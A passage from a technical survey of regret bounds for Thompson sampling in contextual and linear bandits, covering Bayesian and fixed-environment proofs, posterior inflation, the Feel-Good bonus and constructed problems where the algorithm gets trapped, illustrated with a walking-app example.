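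They prove that the lifted ratio is at most 2K for yes-or-no rewards, whatever the model or the prior. The proof again relies on probability matching, which means that the sampled model and the action taken have the same distribution as the true model and its best action. With N candidate models, the Bayesian regret is at most √(2KT log N). This bound holds even if the contexts are chosen by an adversary who has seen all past choices and rewards, as long as the adversary doesn't know the true model.

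With two messages, 1,000 candidate models and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 526 walks. The coin toss lost 500 walks when the messages differed by 0.1, so the bound is too loose to be useful in that case over this many rounds. After a million rounds, the bound is about 5,300 walks, while the coin toss loses 50,000.

The entropy of θ is infinite if the weights are continuous. Neu and colleagues therefore cover the set of possible weights with a fine grid and add a small term for the rounding error. For a logistic model with d weights, the regret is at most

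√(2KT(d log(2SBT + 1) + 1)) = Õ(√(dKT)),

where S is the greatest possible length of the weight vector and B that of the feature vectors. The slope ratio r has disappeared. Take K = 2, d = 10, T = 10,000 and B = 1. With S = 1, the click probabilities stay between 27% and 73%, and the bound is about 2,000. With S = 5, they can range from 0.7% to 99.3%, so r is 38, but the bound rises only to about 2,160. The price is the factor √K, which the older bound doesn't have. Neu and colleagues left open whether it can be reduced to a logarithm.

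A bound of 2,000 in 10,000 rounds is still weak. With S = 1 it falls to 0.024 per round after a million.

*Thompson Sampling Regret Bounds for Contextual Bandits with sub-Gaussian rewards* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to rewards that are not just yes or no, such as revenue. For rewards between 0 and 1, it also reduces the limit on the lifted ratio from 2K to K/2, which halves the regret bound, from 526 to 263 in the example.

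Their bound replaces the entropy of θ with the information that the history provides about θ. Suppose one weight describes how people over 80 respond to gym messages, and nobody over 80 uses the app. Uncertainty about this weight adds to the entropy, but the history never reduces it, so it doesn't add to the regret bound. This information is also finite for continuous weights. In the linear Gaussian model it is half the logarithm of the determinant from the previous argument, and at most (d/2) log(1 + T/d). The lifted ratio is at most of order d in that model, so the regret is again of order d√(T log T). One factor of √d comes from the ratio and the other from the information about θ.

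### Counting mistakes instead of lost reward

All these bounds compare Thompson sampling with someone who knows the true model from the start. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) compares it with the best possible learner that starts with the same prior and also has to explore. The paper proves that, on average, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes as any other policy. Guha and Munagala conjectured this in 2014 and proved it for two actions. An early version of GPT-5.6, a language model, produced the general proof.

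The factor of two can be seen in a single round with two actions. If the first action is best with probability 0.99, the best guess, the first action, is wrong 1% of the time. Thompson sampling is wrong when its draw and the truth disagree, which happens with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198. In the two-weight example the error probabilities are 0.34 and 0.45, a ratio of only 1.3. The theorem extends the factor of two to any number of rounds, and no smaller factor is possible in general.

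A mistake here is a round in which the algorithm doesn't play the action designated as best. If two actions tie for best, a fixed rule designates one of them, and playing the other counts as a mistake. A mistake that loses 0.001 walks counts the same as one that loses 0.5, so Thompson sampling could make fewer than twice as many mistakes as another policy and still have many times its regret, if its mistakes caused larger losses. The result carries over to regret when every mistake loses the same amount, as in the example with one known action, where the loss is always 1/4.

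The theorem also requires the actions to be independent under the prior, so that a reward from one gives no information about the others. This excludes linear models with shared weights. The theorem doesn't cover contexts either, because it requires the best action to stay the same throughout.

### What the proofs assume

A Bayesian bound limits how many environments can have very large regret. Regret in a fixed environment cannot be negative, so if the average is at most 339, no more than 10% of environments drawn from the prior can have regret above 3,390. The bound doesn't identify these environments. The average equals the worst case only if all environments are equally hard, for instance because they are rotations of one another.

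The bounds also need the prior to be the distribution that environments actually come from, and the noise model to be correct. Without these, the true model no longer has the algorithm's posterior as its distribution, and A and A* stop matching. The identity then has a third term:

E[f(A*) − f(A)] = E[U(A) − f(A)] + E[f(A*) − U(A*)] + E[U(A*) − U(A)].

In the two-weight example, dividing the standard deviations by 3 reduces the probability of choosing the second action from 0.34 to 0.11, although the probability that it is the best action is still 0.34. With U equal to 1.5 and 2 for the two actions, the third term is 0.5 × (0.34 − 0.11) = 0.12. The expected regret in that round falls from 0.45 to 0.33 because the narrower distribution explores less. But the proof no longer controls the regret in later rounds, because the third term need not shrink.

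The proofs therefore assume perfect calibration after every history. If the algorithm takes an action with probability 30%, that action must have a 30% chance of being the best, given that history. Calibration on average over histories is not enough. The app that always draws from its prior is calibrated on average, but once the data favour one message, A and A* have different distributions given the history.

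Finally, the sampling has to be exact. Neu and colleagues state that they leave aside the difficulty of sampling from the posterior, so their Õ(√(dKT)) bound for logistic rewards doesn't cover the Laplace approximation or quantify the regret that an approximation adds.

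## Proofs for one fixed environment, and why they widen the posterior

A Bayesian regret bound averages over environments, so regret can be large in a particular one. The walking app has one population of users, and its designers may want a guarantee for that population, whatever its true weights are. Probability matching doesn't provide that guarantee, because the true weights are now fixed rather than drawn from the prior.

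Agrawal and Goyal proved the first guarantee of this kind for Thompson sampling with contexts. They assume that mean rewards are linear in d unknown weights, and that the weight vector and every feature vector have norm at most 1. An adversary may choose each round's feature vectors after seeing all earlier actions and rewards. The algorithm computes a normal posterior, but the proof holds even if the prior is wrong or the noise isn't normal, as long as the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R.

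The algorithm differs from ordinary linear Thompson sampling only in multiplying the posterior's standard deviations by √(9d ln(T/δ)), where δ is the probability that the regret bound fails. With ten weights, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, this factor is 33. In the earlier example with two weights, it would be 15 over the same number of rounds, and the probability of taking the second action would rise from 0.34 to 0.49.

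### The proof step by step

The proof starts with how far the estimates can be from the truth. Let s(a) be the uninflated posterior standard deviation of action a's mean reward, taking R = 1. With high probability, every action's estimated reward is within ℓ·s(a) of its true mean reward in every round, where

ℓ = √(d ln(t³/δ)) + 1.

The 1 covers the pull of the prior towards zero. With ten weights, ℓ reaches 18.5 after 10,000 rounds.

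The draw is also likely to put each action's sampled reward within about √(4d ln t) inflated standard deviations of the estimated reward, or √(4 ln(tK)) if there are few actions. Adding the estimate's distance from the true reward puts each sampled reward within g·s(a) of the true one. In the example, g is 655 if there are many actions.

Agrawal and Goyal then divide the actions into two groups. An action is *saturated* if its mean reward is more than g·s(a) below that of the best action. Its reward is then known precisely enough that a typical draw for it does not exceed the best action's true reward. All other actions are *unsaturated*. Taking an unsaturated action loses at most g·s(a), so a large loss occurs only when the action's reward is very uncertain, and the observation reduces that uncertainty. The best action is always unsaturated because its gap is zero. Other actions can move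 between the groups as the contexts change.

This division is unnecessary in proofs without contexts, where counting trials is enough. Each trial of a worse action adds one observation of it, so after enough trials the algorithm stops taking it. With contexts, a trial can lose a lot of reward and provide little information. For example, when the noise variance is 1, an action with a feature vector of length 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the inverse covariance, but its reward may be 0.5 below the best.

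The proof therefore has to show that the algorithm keeps taking unsaturated actions. The algorithm takes one whenever the draw is optimistic, meaning that it gives the best action a score at or above its true mean reward, because no saturated action can then score higher unless the draw is unusually far from its mean. The inflation factor ensures that optimistic draws happen often enough.

The best action's sampled reward is normal and centered on its estimate, which may be too low by as much as ℓ·s(a). In the example, that shortfall is 18.5 uninflated standard deviations, or 18.5/33 = 0.56 inflated ones. With inflation, the sample therefore reaches the action's true mean reward with probability 0.29 in this worst case. The proof uses a looser lower bound that holds in every round, p = 1/(4e√π) ≈ 0.05. Without inflation, the worst-case probability would be about 10⁻⁷⁶, and the algorithm might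 never take the best action again.

An optimistic draw in one round out of twenty is enough to control the regret in the other nineteen. Let b be the unsaturated action with the smallest standard deviation. With probability of about p or more, the algorithm takes some unsaturated action, whose standard deviation is at least s(b). The expected standard deviation of the action taken is therefore at least about p·s(b). Taking b would lose at most g·s(b). The action that the algorithm actually takes had a sampled reward at least as high as b's, and each sampled reward is within g standard deviations of the truth, so it loses at most 2g·s(b) + g·s(a). Replacing s(b) by the expected standard deviation divided by p gives

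expected regret in the round ≤ (3g/p) × expected s(a), plus a term that shrinks as 1/t².

The determinant argument from the Bayesian proofs limits the sum of s(a) over all rounds to order √(dT ln T). A concentration inequality for sums of dependent random variables then turns the bound on expected regret into one on the regret that actually occurs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is

O( d^1.5 √T (ln T + √(ln T · ln(1/δ))) ).

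With K actions, d√(T ln K) can replace d^1.5 √T if it is smaller.

### Where the extra √d comes from

The power of 1.5 on d comes from three factors of √d. The sum of the standard deviations contributes one, and inflating the posterior contributes another. The third appears because a draw in d dimensions can stray from the estimate by about √d standard deviations in its worst direction.

The regret bound for a confidence-bound rule has only two of these factors, because the rule makes no random draw. Its regret is about ℓ times the sum of the standard deviations, which gives √d × √(dT) = d√T. The Bayesian proofs also give d√T, because they don't inflate the posterior. Agrawal and Goyal cite a lower bound of Ω(d√T) that Dani and colleagues proved in 2008 for infinitely many actions, and an upper bound of order d√T log T that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved in 2011 for a confidence-bound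 rule. The guarantee for inflated Thompson sampling is therefore worse by a factor of about √d, or 10 with a hundred weights, but each round takes much less computation when there are many actions.

The inflation has to grow with √d because the estimation error can be that large in some directions. Measured in posterior standard deviations, the estimate has d roughly independent errors of size 1, whose squares add up to about d, so the error vector has a length of about √d. The error is typically about one standard deviation in a direction fixed in advance, but √d in the direction of the error vector itself. An adversary who has seen the rewards can offer a best action in exactly the direction where the estimate is too low. An uninflated draw still has a spread of only one standard deviation there. With a hundred weights, it would have to exceed its mean by about ten standard deviations to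 reach the action's true value, which has a probability of around 10⁻²³.

*Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (Abeille and Lazaric, 2017) reaches the same d^1.5 √T rate with a different proof. It bounds each round's regret by the largest regret that any plausible weight vector could cause, and optimistic draws reduce this bound over time. The regret is then at most 1/p times that of an always-optimistic algorithm. The paper also shows that the inflation must be of order √(d log T) to keep p from falling as d grows.

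*Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* (Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári, 2026) removes the pessimistic rounds from the analysis, but the extra factor remains. In each round, its algorithm adds the *absolute value* of the random part of an action's score to the action's estimated reward. It can do this by finding the best action for the draw and for its mirror image, then taking the one with the higher score. For any fixed action, the average bonus equals that of a confidence-bound rule, so the algorithm is optimistic on average and its proof needs no constant p.

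The regret bound is still Õ(d^1.5 √T). The algorithm takes an action that happens to line up with the draw, rather than a fixed action, and the bonus for such an action can be about √d times the average. Kitamura and colleagues tried taking the maximum over several draws, which approaches a confidence-bound rule as the number of draws grows, but they have no regret bound for a finite number.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

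An inflation factor chosen to make a proof work has no obvious Bayesian meaning. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, supply one. They sample from an *α-posterior*, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to a power α between 0 and 1. In the linear Gaussian model, its inverse covariance is

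Σ₀⁻¹ + α Σₛ xₛxₛᵀ/σ²,

where Σ₀ is the prior covariance and the sum runs over past rounds. Each observation counts as a fraction α of an observation. With α = 0.1, ten observations have the effect of one.

Once the data outweigh the prior, using the α-posterior is about the same as multiplying the posterior variance by 1/α and the standard deviation by 1/√α. Suppose α = 0.1, the prior and noise variances are both 1, and the algorithm has observed one weight directly 1,000 times. The ordinary posterior variance is 1/1,001 and the α-posterior variance is 1/101, so the standard deviation is 3.15 times larger, close to 1/√α = 3.16. After a single observation, the variances are 1/2 and 1/1.1, and the standard deviation is only 1.35 times larger. The α-posterior therefore explores less in the first rounds than an algorithm that also inflates the prior.

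With α = 1/d, which corresponds to an inflation factor of √d, Jaiswal and colleagues prove an expected regret of O(d^1.5 √T log T). The algorithm doesn't need a failure probability δ as an input. The proof also covers non-normal priors and reward distributions, as long as the reward variance stays within fixed limits. It shows that optimistic draws remain likely by using a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which posteriors approach a normal shape as data accumulate. The action set has to be the same in every round, so the result doesn't cover changing contexts.

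If α doesn't shrink as d grows, their upper bound on the regret grows exponentially with d, because the proof's lower bound on the probability of an optimistic draw falls exponentially. This doesn't prove that the regret itself grows exponentially.

They also prove a lower bound for α of order 1/d. The algorithm can set each of d features anywhere between −1 and 1, and the true weights all have size √(d/T) and unknown signs. The best action sets each feature to the sign of its weight. With ten weights and 10,000 rounds, each weight is ±0.032.

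Since each observation counts as a tenth, the data are worth at most 1,000 observations by the end, so each sampled weight has a standard deviation of at least 0.032. Even if the estimate were exactly right, the draw would have the wrong sign with probability Φ(−1) = 0.16. Each wrong sign loses 0.063, so the ten weights together lose about 0.1 per round on average. The sampled weights are less certain earlier on, so total regret is more than 1,000. With the ordinary posterior, the standard deviation at the end could be as small as 0.01, and the draw would have the wrong sign less than 0.1% of the time.

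In general, the loss per round is of order d × √(d/T), which adds up to d^1.5 √T over T rounds. With this much inflation, a better proof could not improve the worst-case rate. But the lower bound weakens quickly as α grows beyond 1/d, so it doesn't show that unmodified Thompson sampling has the same rate. However, the unmodified algorithm has linear regret in some constructed environments.

### A bonus for models that predict high rewards

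Inflation makes the draws more variable in every direction, whereas the proof only needs them to be optimistic about the best action. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, adds the optimism directly. Let f(θ, x, a) be the reward that model θ predicts for action a in context x, and let f(θ, x) be its prediction for the action it rates best. The algorithm samples a model with probability proportional to

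p₀(θ) × exp( −Σₛ [ η (f(θ, xₛ, aₛ) − rₛ)² − λ min(b, f(θ, xₛ)) ] ),

where p₀ is the prior and the sum runs over past rounds. The squared error penalizes models that fit the observed rewards badly, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The term with λ is the *Feel-Good* bonus, which favors models that predict a high best reward in the contexts seen so far. The constant b caps the bonus, and λ = 0 gives ordinary Thompson sampling.

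Suppose λ is 0.01, and two models fit the results for message A equally well, but one predicts that message B would work 30 percentage points better. If the app only sends A, the data never distinguish between these models. The bonus multiplies the relative weight of the optimistic model by e^0.003 each round, which is a factor of 1.35 after 100 rounds and 20 after 1,000. Eventually the algorithm draws that model and sends B. If the prediction is 0.3 too high and η = 0.25, each trial of B reduces the logarithm of the model's relative weight by 0.0225 on average. This is more than seven times what the bonus adds per round, so the model loses its added weight in far fewer trials of B than the number of rounds it took to gain it.

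The proof relies on an identity for the regret in a round:

regret = [ f(θₜ, xₜ, aₜ) − μ(xₜ, aₜ) ] − [ f(θₜ, xₜ) − maxₐ μ(xₜ, a) ].

The difference in the first brackets is how much the sampled model overestimates the reward of the action taken, and the second is how much it overestimates the best available reward. The second difference averages zero in a Bayesian analysis, but in a fixed environment it can stay negative for a long time, so the draws are pessimistic and the regret is larger. The bonus prevents this prolonged pessimism.

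The remaining step is to bound how much the sampled model overestimates the reward of the action taken. The algorithm takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that model, so the action and the prediction error are dependent. Zhang introduces a *decoupling coefficient*, which bounds the overestimate in terms of the squared prediction error when the model and action are drawn independently. That error shrinks as data accumulate. The coefficient is at most K with K actions and at most d with linear rewards. For linear rewards, the expected regret is O(d√(T ln T)), even if an adversary chooses the contexts. One factor of √d comes from the decoupling coefficient and the other from learning d weights.

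The proof still widens the posterior, but by a constant factor, however many weights there are. It sets η to 0.25, whereas the exact posterior would have η = 2 if the noise were normal with a standard deviation of ½, the largest that Zhang allows. Apart from the bonus, the sampling distribution is therefore √8 ≈ 2.8 times as wide as the exact posterior.

The result also holds beyond linear models. With N candidate reward functions, one of which is true, the regret is at most 4√((K + 2)T ln N). For two messages, 1,000 candidates and 10,000 rounds, this is about four times Neu and colleagues' Bayesian bound, so removing the average over environments raises the bound by only a constant factor here.

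The bonus makes sampling much harder. The maximum over actions in f(θ, x) makes the posterior non-normal, and Huix, Zhang and Durmus (2023), in *Tight Regret and Complexity Bounds for Thompson Sampling via Langevin Monte Carlo*, point out that exact sampling is intractable even for linear rewards. They replace the cap with a smooth function and sample approximately, by taking many small, noisy steps towards models with higher posterior probability. This keeps the regret at Õ(d√T), but requires on the order of dT⁴ data evaluations for the basic method and dT² for a version that corrects each step. With ten weights and 10,000 rounds, dT² is a billion, while ordinary linear Thompson sampling needs one normal draw per round.

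Zhang's bound is also a bound on expected regret, which leaves open how bad an unlucky run can be. If the expected regret is at most 1,000, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the regret stays below 20,000 with probability 95%, and below a million with probability 99.9%. Li, Zhao and Gu (2026), in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling*, show that the tail is much thinner. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret for linear rewards is

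O( d√T log(2T) + √T log(1/δ) ).

The main idea is to apply Markov's inequality to the exponential of the loss instead of the loss itself, which turns a factor of 1/δ into a logarithm. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% only increases log(1/δ) from about 3 to 7. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, developed part of the argument.

The same bound holds for a variant whose bonus depends only on the current context, so the app favors models that predict a high reward for the current user. In that variant, λ is of order √T instead of 1/√T because the bonus no longer accumulates over rounds.

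### Action sets without corners or flat faces

Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, instead looked for action sets on which linear Thompson sampling works without inflation or a bonus. If the set is smooth and strongly convex, the regret over n rounds is O(d√n log n) with high probability. This was the first proof that unmodified linear Thompson sampling can have the best possible dependence on d in a fixed environment.

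In the simplest example, the set of actions is a ball. Suppose the app can vary d features of a message continuously, and the allowed combinations are all vectors of length at most 1. For a weight vector w, the best action is the vector of length 1 in the same direction, so any error in the direction of the draw changes the action a little.

Suppose there are two features and the true weights are (1, 0). If the draw is (1, 0.1), the algorithm takes the action (0.995, 0.0995). It loses 0.005 in expected reward, and the observation adds 0.0099 to the inverse covariance in the second direction. If the draw is (1, 0.05), it loses 0.00125 and the observation adds 0.0025. In both cases the information gained is about twice the regret, whether or not the draw is optimistic. Proofs based on optimism don't count what the algorithm learns from pessimistic draws, so they require more exploration than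 the algorithm needs.

A rough calculation shows why the regret has the right order. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the true weights have length 1, and the inverse covariance in each direction perpendicular to the weights is v. The estimate and the draw each add an error with variance 1/v, so the action's squared component in that direction is about 2/v. Each round then increases v by about 2/v, so v is about 2√t after t rounds. The regret in a round is half the sum of the squared components over d − 1 directions, or (d − 1)/(2√t). Summing over T rounds gives (d − 1)√T, or 900 for ten features and 10,000 rounds. The calculation ignores the early rounds, when the errors aren't small.

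The conditions on the action set exclude the shapes for which this argument fails. One example is a square in which both features range from −1 to 1. When both weights are positive, the best action is the corner (1, 1). Draws of (1, 0.4) and (1, 0.5) therefore lead to the same action, and the small difference between them produces no exploration. Because the square has flat sides, a small error in the weights can also move the action a long way. If the true weights are (1, 0.01), a draw of (1, −0.01) moves the action from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The loss is 0.02, which is proportional to the error in the weights. In the ball, the same error would lose about 0.0002, because there the loss is proportional to the error squared.

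The formal condition concerns J(w), the highest reward available in the set if the true weights were w. For some norm and some positive constants m and M, the gap at any w between J² and its tangent plane at any w′ must lie between (m/2)‖w − w′‖² and (M/2)‖w − w′‖². The lower limit excludes corners and the upper limit excludes flat sides. The set must also contain a small ball around the origin. Abeille and colleagues needed this for their proof but don't think it is essential.

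The bound gets worse as M/m increases. The ratio is 1 for a ball. Sets defined by limiting the sum of |xᵢ|^q also qualify for any q above 1, but the ratio is 10 for q = 11 and grows without limit as the set approaches a cube.

The theorem doesn't cover the original version of the walking app. The app's K messages are a finite set of points, so small changes in the draw usually leave the choice unchanged. The theorem also requires the action set to stay the same in every round, but a new user normally changes the feature vectors. Exactly which action sets allow the optimal dependence on d is an open problem, according to Abeille and colleagues.

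### Comparing the bounds

The table lists results for linear rewards. The first six are for a fixed environment, and the last is the Bayesian result, included for comparison. Inflation factors apply to standard deviations.

| Algorithm | Assumptions | Inflation factor | Regret bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence-bound rule | Contexts may change | None, because it doesn't sample | Õ(d√T) |
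| Inflated Thompson sampling (Agrawal and Goyal) | Contexts may change | √(9d ln(T/δ)) | Õ(d^1.5 √T) |
| α-posterior with α = 1/d (Jaiswal and colleagues) | Fixed action set, regular prior and rewards | About √d | O(d^1.5 √T log T), with a lower bound of Ω(d^1.5 √T) |
| Absolute perturbations (Kitamura and colleagues) | Fixed action set | Order √(d log T) | Õ(d^1.5 √T) |
| Feel-Good Thompson sampling (Zhang; Li and colleagues) | Contexts may change, prior covers the true weights | A constant, plus the bonus | Õ(d√T) |
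| Unmodified Thompson sampling (Abeille and colleagues) | Fixed, smooth and strongly convex action set | 1 | O(d√T log T) |
| Unmodified Thompson sampling, Bayesian regret | True weights drawn from the prior | 1 | Õ(d√T) |

None of these rates predicts how much reward an algorithm will lose in practice. With d = 10 weights, T = 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.05 and many actions, the constants in Agrawal and Goyal's proof give a leading term of about 180 million. Regret cannot exceed 10,000 in this case, because they assume that no action is more than 1 worse than the best. Their bound would fall below the number of rounds only after about 10¹⁴ rounds. The constants in Li and colleagues' theorem give about 16,000 for the same d, T and δ, where regret cannot exceed 20,000.

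Much of the excess comes from the proofs. Agrawal and Goyal's proof uses an optimism probability of 0.05, although the normal distribution gives 0.29. With g = 655, an action with a feature vector of length 1 needs at least 429,000 observations to become saturated, so no such action does in 10,000 rounds.

The rest comes from guarding against the worst case, in which users arrive in an order designed to exploit the errors in the app's estimates. Users don't normally arrive that way. If the best action's direction is unrelated to the estimation error, the estimate is typically too low by at most about one standard deviation, and an uninflated draw makes up for that with probability about 0.16, however many weights there are.

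An algorithm with a better regret bound can still perform worse. Confidence-bound rules have regret bounds that are smaller than those of inflated Thompson sampling by a factor of √d, and unmodified Thompson sampling has no general guarantee for fixed environments at all. Yet in Russo and Van Roy's simulation, unmodified Thompson sampling had much lower regret than confidence-bound rules with margins taken from theory.

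## Constructed problems that trap the algorithm

Hamidi and Bayati showed that linear Thompson sampling needs a wider posterior to have a guarantee in every fixed environment, a question that Russo and colleagues' tutorial had left open. They constructed problems in which the unmodified algorithm can take an extremely long time to try the best action, because another action looks better and taking it doesn't provide the information that would correct the mistake.

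### An action that lines up with the error

The clearest example uses an adversary who knows the true weights. Suppose there are 100 independent weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, which is also the algorithm's prior, and the noise variance is 1. In each of the first 100 rounds, only one action is available, and its reward is a different weight plus noise. The algorithm then estimates each weight as half the reward it saw, with a posterior variance of ½. The estimates and their errors (true value minus estimate) also have a variance of ½, so the squared estimates and the squared errors each add up to about 50.

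From then on, the adversary offers the same two actions in every round. One is the zero vector, whose mean reward is 0 whatever the weights are. In the walking app, this would be sending no message, if the reward counts only extra walks. The other action is

A = (2 × error vector − estimate vector) / 10.

The error and the estimate are nearly unrelated, so the estimated reward of A is about −50/10 = −5. Adding the error's contribution of 2 × 50/10 = 10 gives A a true mean reward of about +5. The squared length of A is (4 × 50 + 50)/100 = 2.5, so its reward has a posterior variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. Thompson sampling takes A only if its sampled reward is above 0, which has probability Φ(−5/1.118) = Φ(−4.47), or about four in a million.

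Taking the zero action leaves the inverse covariance and the estimates unchanged, so the probability of trying A is the same in the next round. The first trial of A takes about 260,000 rounds on average, and each round of waiting adds 5 to the regret. A single trial would usually end the trap, because it would raise A's estimated reward from −5 to about 0.6.

A lies close to the error vector, which is the worst case that the inflation in Agrawal and Goyal's proof guards against. A valid confidence-bound rule avoids the trap because its margin must be at least as wide as the error, which is about ten posterior standard deviations long, so A's score is at least −5 + 11.2 = 6.2.

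With 25 weights instead of 100, the probability of taking A would be 1.3% per round. With 400 weights, it would be about 2 in 10¹⁹. Doubling the posterior's standard deviations has the same effect on this probability as dividing the number of weights by 4. An inflation factor of 2 therefore shortens the wait to about 80 rounds with 100 weights, but with 10,000 weights the same wait requires a factor of 20. The required factor grows with the square root of the number of weights, in line with the √d in the proofs.

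The Bayesian regret bounds are still valid, but they don't cover these problems because they require the available actions to depend on the true weights only through the past.

### Data that are better than the algorithm assumes

Few real problems contain an adversary who knows the true weights, so Hamidi and Bayati also constructed a trap from a schedule of actions fixed in advance. This trap works only if the algorithm assumes the wrong prior variance or the wrong noise variance.

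The building block has two weights and lasts three rounds. The algorithm can observe only the first weight in round one and only the second in round two, and in round three it chooses which to observe again. It assumes the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1. Suppose the prior variance is correct but the rewards have no noise.

If the true weights are 1 and −1, the estimates after two rounds are 0.5 and −0.5, because the algorithm attributes half of each reward to noise. In round three it observes the first weight again with probability Φ(1) = 0.84, and that estimate rises to 0.67. The second estimate stays at −0.5, so the estimates sum to 0.17, although the true weights sum to 0. With probability 0.16 the algorithm observes the second weight instead and the estimates sum to −0.17, so the average sum is 0.11.

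The algorithm tends to look again at the weight that seems higher, and the second look corrects an estimate that was too close to zero. High weights therefore get their correction more often than low ones. Noise has the opposite effect, since a weight that seems high partly because of lucky noise tends to fall back at the second look. If the true prior variance is σ² and the true noise variance is τ², the average sum of the two estimates is

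0.564 (σ² − τ²) / (6√(σ² + τ² + 2)).

The two effects cancel when the variances are equal, and without noise the sum averages 0.054. In a revision of *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, Hamidi and Bayati (2020) trace this bias to two causes, the mismatch between the variances and the random choice in round three. They call the second *randomization bias*.

A bias of 0.054 is small, but it has the same sign in every pair, so it adds up. Suppose the algorithm goes through n separate pairs, then in every later round chooses between the zero action and an action A whose true reward is minus the sum of all the weights, divided by √n. This reward has mean 0 and variance 2, so A is the better action half the time. The bias makes A's estimated reward about 0.054√n too low, while the standard deviation of its sampled reward is 0.91 for any n.

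If the true reward of A is 1.4, one standard deviation above its mean, the algorithm takes A with probability 0.16 per round with 1,000 pairs and about 2 in ten million with 10,000 pairs. Hamidi and Bayati prove that regret grows linearly for a number of rounds that is exponential in the number of weights. They average regret over environments drawn from the true prior, so it must grow linearly in at least some fixed environments too.

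This trap works even when the algorithm has observed every weight exactly. The correct posterior would then have no spread, so the algorithm's sampling distribution is too wide. The algorithm still explores too little because the distribution's center is so far from the truth in the one direction that matters. If the noise is larger than assumed, the bias changes sign, and the sum of the weights with a plus sign becomes the trap.

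The revised paper suggests that a company could set such a trap for a competitor's platform by taking part through intermediaries. The company would need to know only whether the platform overestimates or underestimates the noise relative to the prior variance, and wouldn't have to watch the platform's decisions. This is less alarming because the trap needs many weights. In the noiseless case it barely works with 2,000 weights, and setting up 10,000 pairs takes 30,000 rounds.

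### Three actions that never change

In Hamidi and Bayati's second example, the same three actions are available in every round, and the only mistake is in the prior mean.

Suppose there are 300 weights, which the algorithm assumes are centered on 0 but which are really centered on 1. The first action is the zero vector, so its reward is 0. The reward for the second action, B, is minus one-tenth of the sum of the first 100 weights. The reward for the third, C, is B's reward plus one-tenth of the sum of the other 200 weights. The true rewards are therefore about −10 for B and +10 for C.

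All three actions have an estimated reward of 0 at first, and the algorithm starts with B a quarter of the time. When it does, it receives a reward of about −10, which lowers the estimate for B to −5. C depends on the same 100 weights, so its estimate also falls to −5, with a standard deviation of 1.58. The probability of taking C is then Φ(−3.16), or about 1 in 1,300 per round. The algorithm almost always chooses the zero action, which loses 10 each time and provides no information. If the weights were centered on 2, the probability of taking C would be about 1 in 8 billion.

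This problem is more realistic than the other two, because an app's designers might well assume that message features have no effect on average when in fact most of them help. Each weight is only one standard deviation from its assumed mean, but all 300 errors have the same sign, so they add up in C.

A wrong prior can also trap the algorithm without any shared weights. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe actions succeed half the time, and the prior assigns probability 1/T² to each risky action succeeding three quarters of the time. Over T rounds, Thompson sampling will almost certainly never try a risky action. If one of them is good, the algorithm loses ¼ in expected reward in nearly every round.

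### A good model that the algorithm rarely draws

Zhang constructed a trap that does not use a linear model, and this trap motivated the Feel-Good bonus. There are two actions and N candidate models, and the models are equally likely under the prior. Every model predicts a reward of 0.5 for the first action. For the second action, the true model predicts a reward of 1 and all the others predict 0.4 or less.

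The algorithm takes the second action only if it draws the true model, which has probability 1/N. Otherwise it takes the first action and receives a reward that every model predicted equally well, so the posterior doesn't change. The regret after T rounds is therefore at least 0.5T(1 − 1/N)^T. With 1,000 models, the algorithm needs 1,000 rounds on average to draw the true model for the first time, and its regret by then is about 500.

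When N = T, the lower bound grows linearly, at about 0.18T. With a million models and a million rounds, it is about 184,000. Other algorithms have regret of order √(KT ln N) for any set of N models that contains the true one, or about 5,300 here before constants. The Bayesian regret is still small because the true model is only one of a million. When the truth is drawn from the prior, the expected loss from waiting for the algorithm to sample this model is less than 1.

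Widening the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power doesn't help here, because the data are equally likely under all the models and remain so at any power. Zhang notes that randomly perturbing past rewards, another common way to add exploration, fails for the same reason. The Feel-Good bonus does help, because the true model predicts a best reward of 1 and the others predict 0.5. With a million rounds and λ = 1/√T = 0.001, the bonus offsets the million-to-one odds after about 28,000 rounds. Zhang also notes that a bonus that starts large and shrinks over time could keep the total regret in this example below a constant.

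### How artificial the traps are

One of the two features that make these problems hard is a safe action that gives no information about the better one. In the example with 100 weights, suppose the adversary had to replace the zero vector with an action that has A's features scaled down to a tenth. Its reward would be 0.5, and each trial would give a little information about A. After about 80 rounds the estimated reward of A would reach 0, and the algorithm would choose A about half the time. The trap would cause a regret of at most a few hundred instead of over a million.

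The second feature is that the estimate for the good action is many standard deviations too low. This can happen because the action lines up with the estimation error, or because the prior gives almost no weight to models in which the action is good.

Safe actions that reveal little are common in practice, such as an app sending nothing or a doctor keeping to the standard treatment. Large errors in exactly the wrong direction are less common, because the best action's direction is usually unrelated to the error. In *Geometry-Aware Approaches for Balancing Performance and Theoretical Guarantees in Linear Bandits*, Luo and Bayati therefore argue that bad instances are unlikely to occur often, and that this explains why Thompson sampling does well in practice despite its pessimistic bounds.

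Thompson sampling can be trapped even without an adversary or a wrong noise model. *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions* (Zhang and Combes, 2021) studies problems in which each action consists of several parts and the algorithm observes the result of each part. Suppose a driver chooses every day between two routes with ten separate road segments each, and the reward is the number of segments without a traffic jam. The segments of the first route are always clear, and those of the second are clear 90% of the time. The algorithm uses the right likelihood and a uniform prior for each segment.

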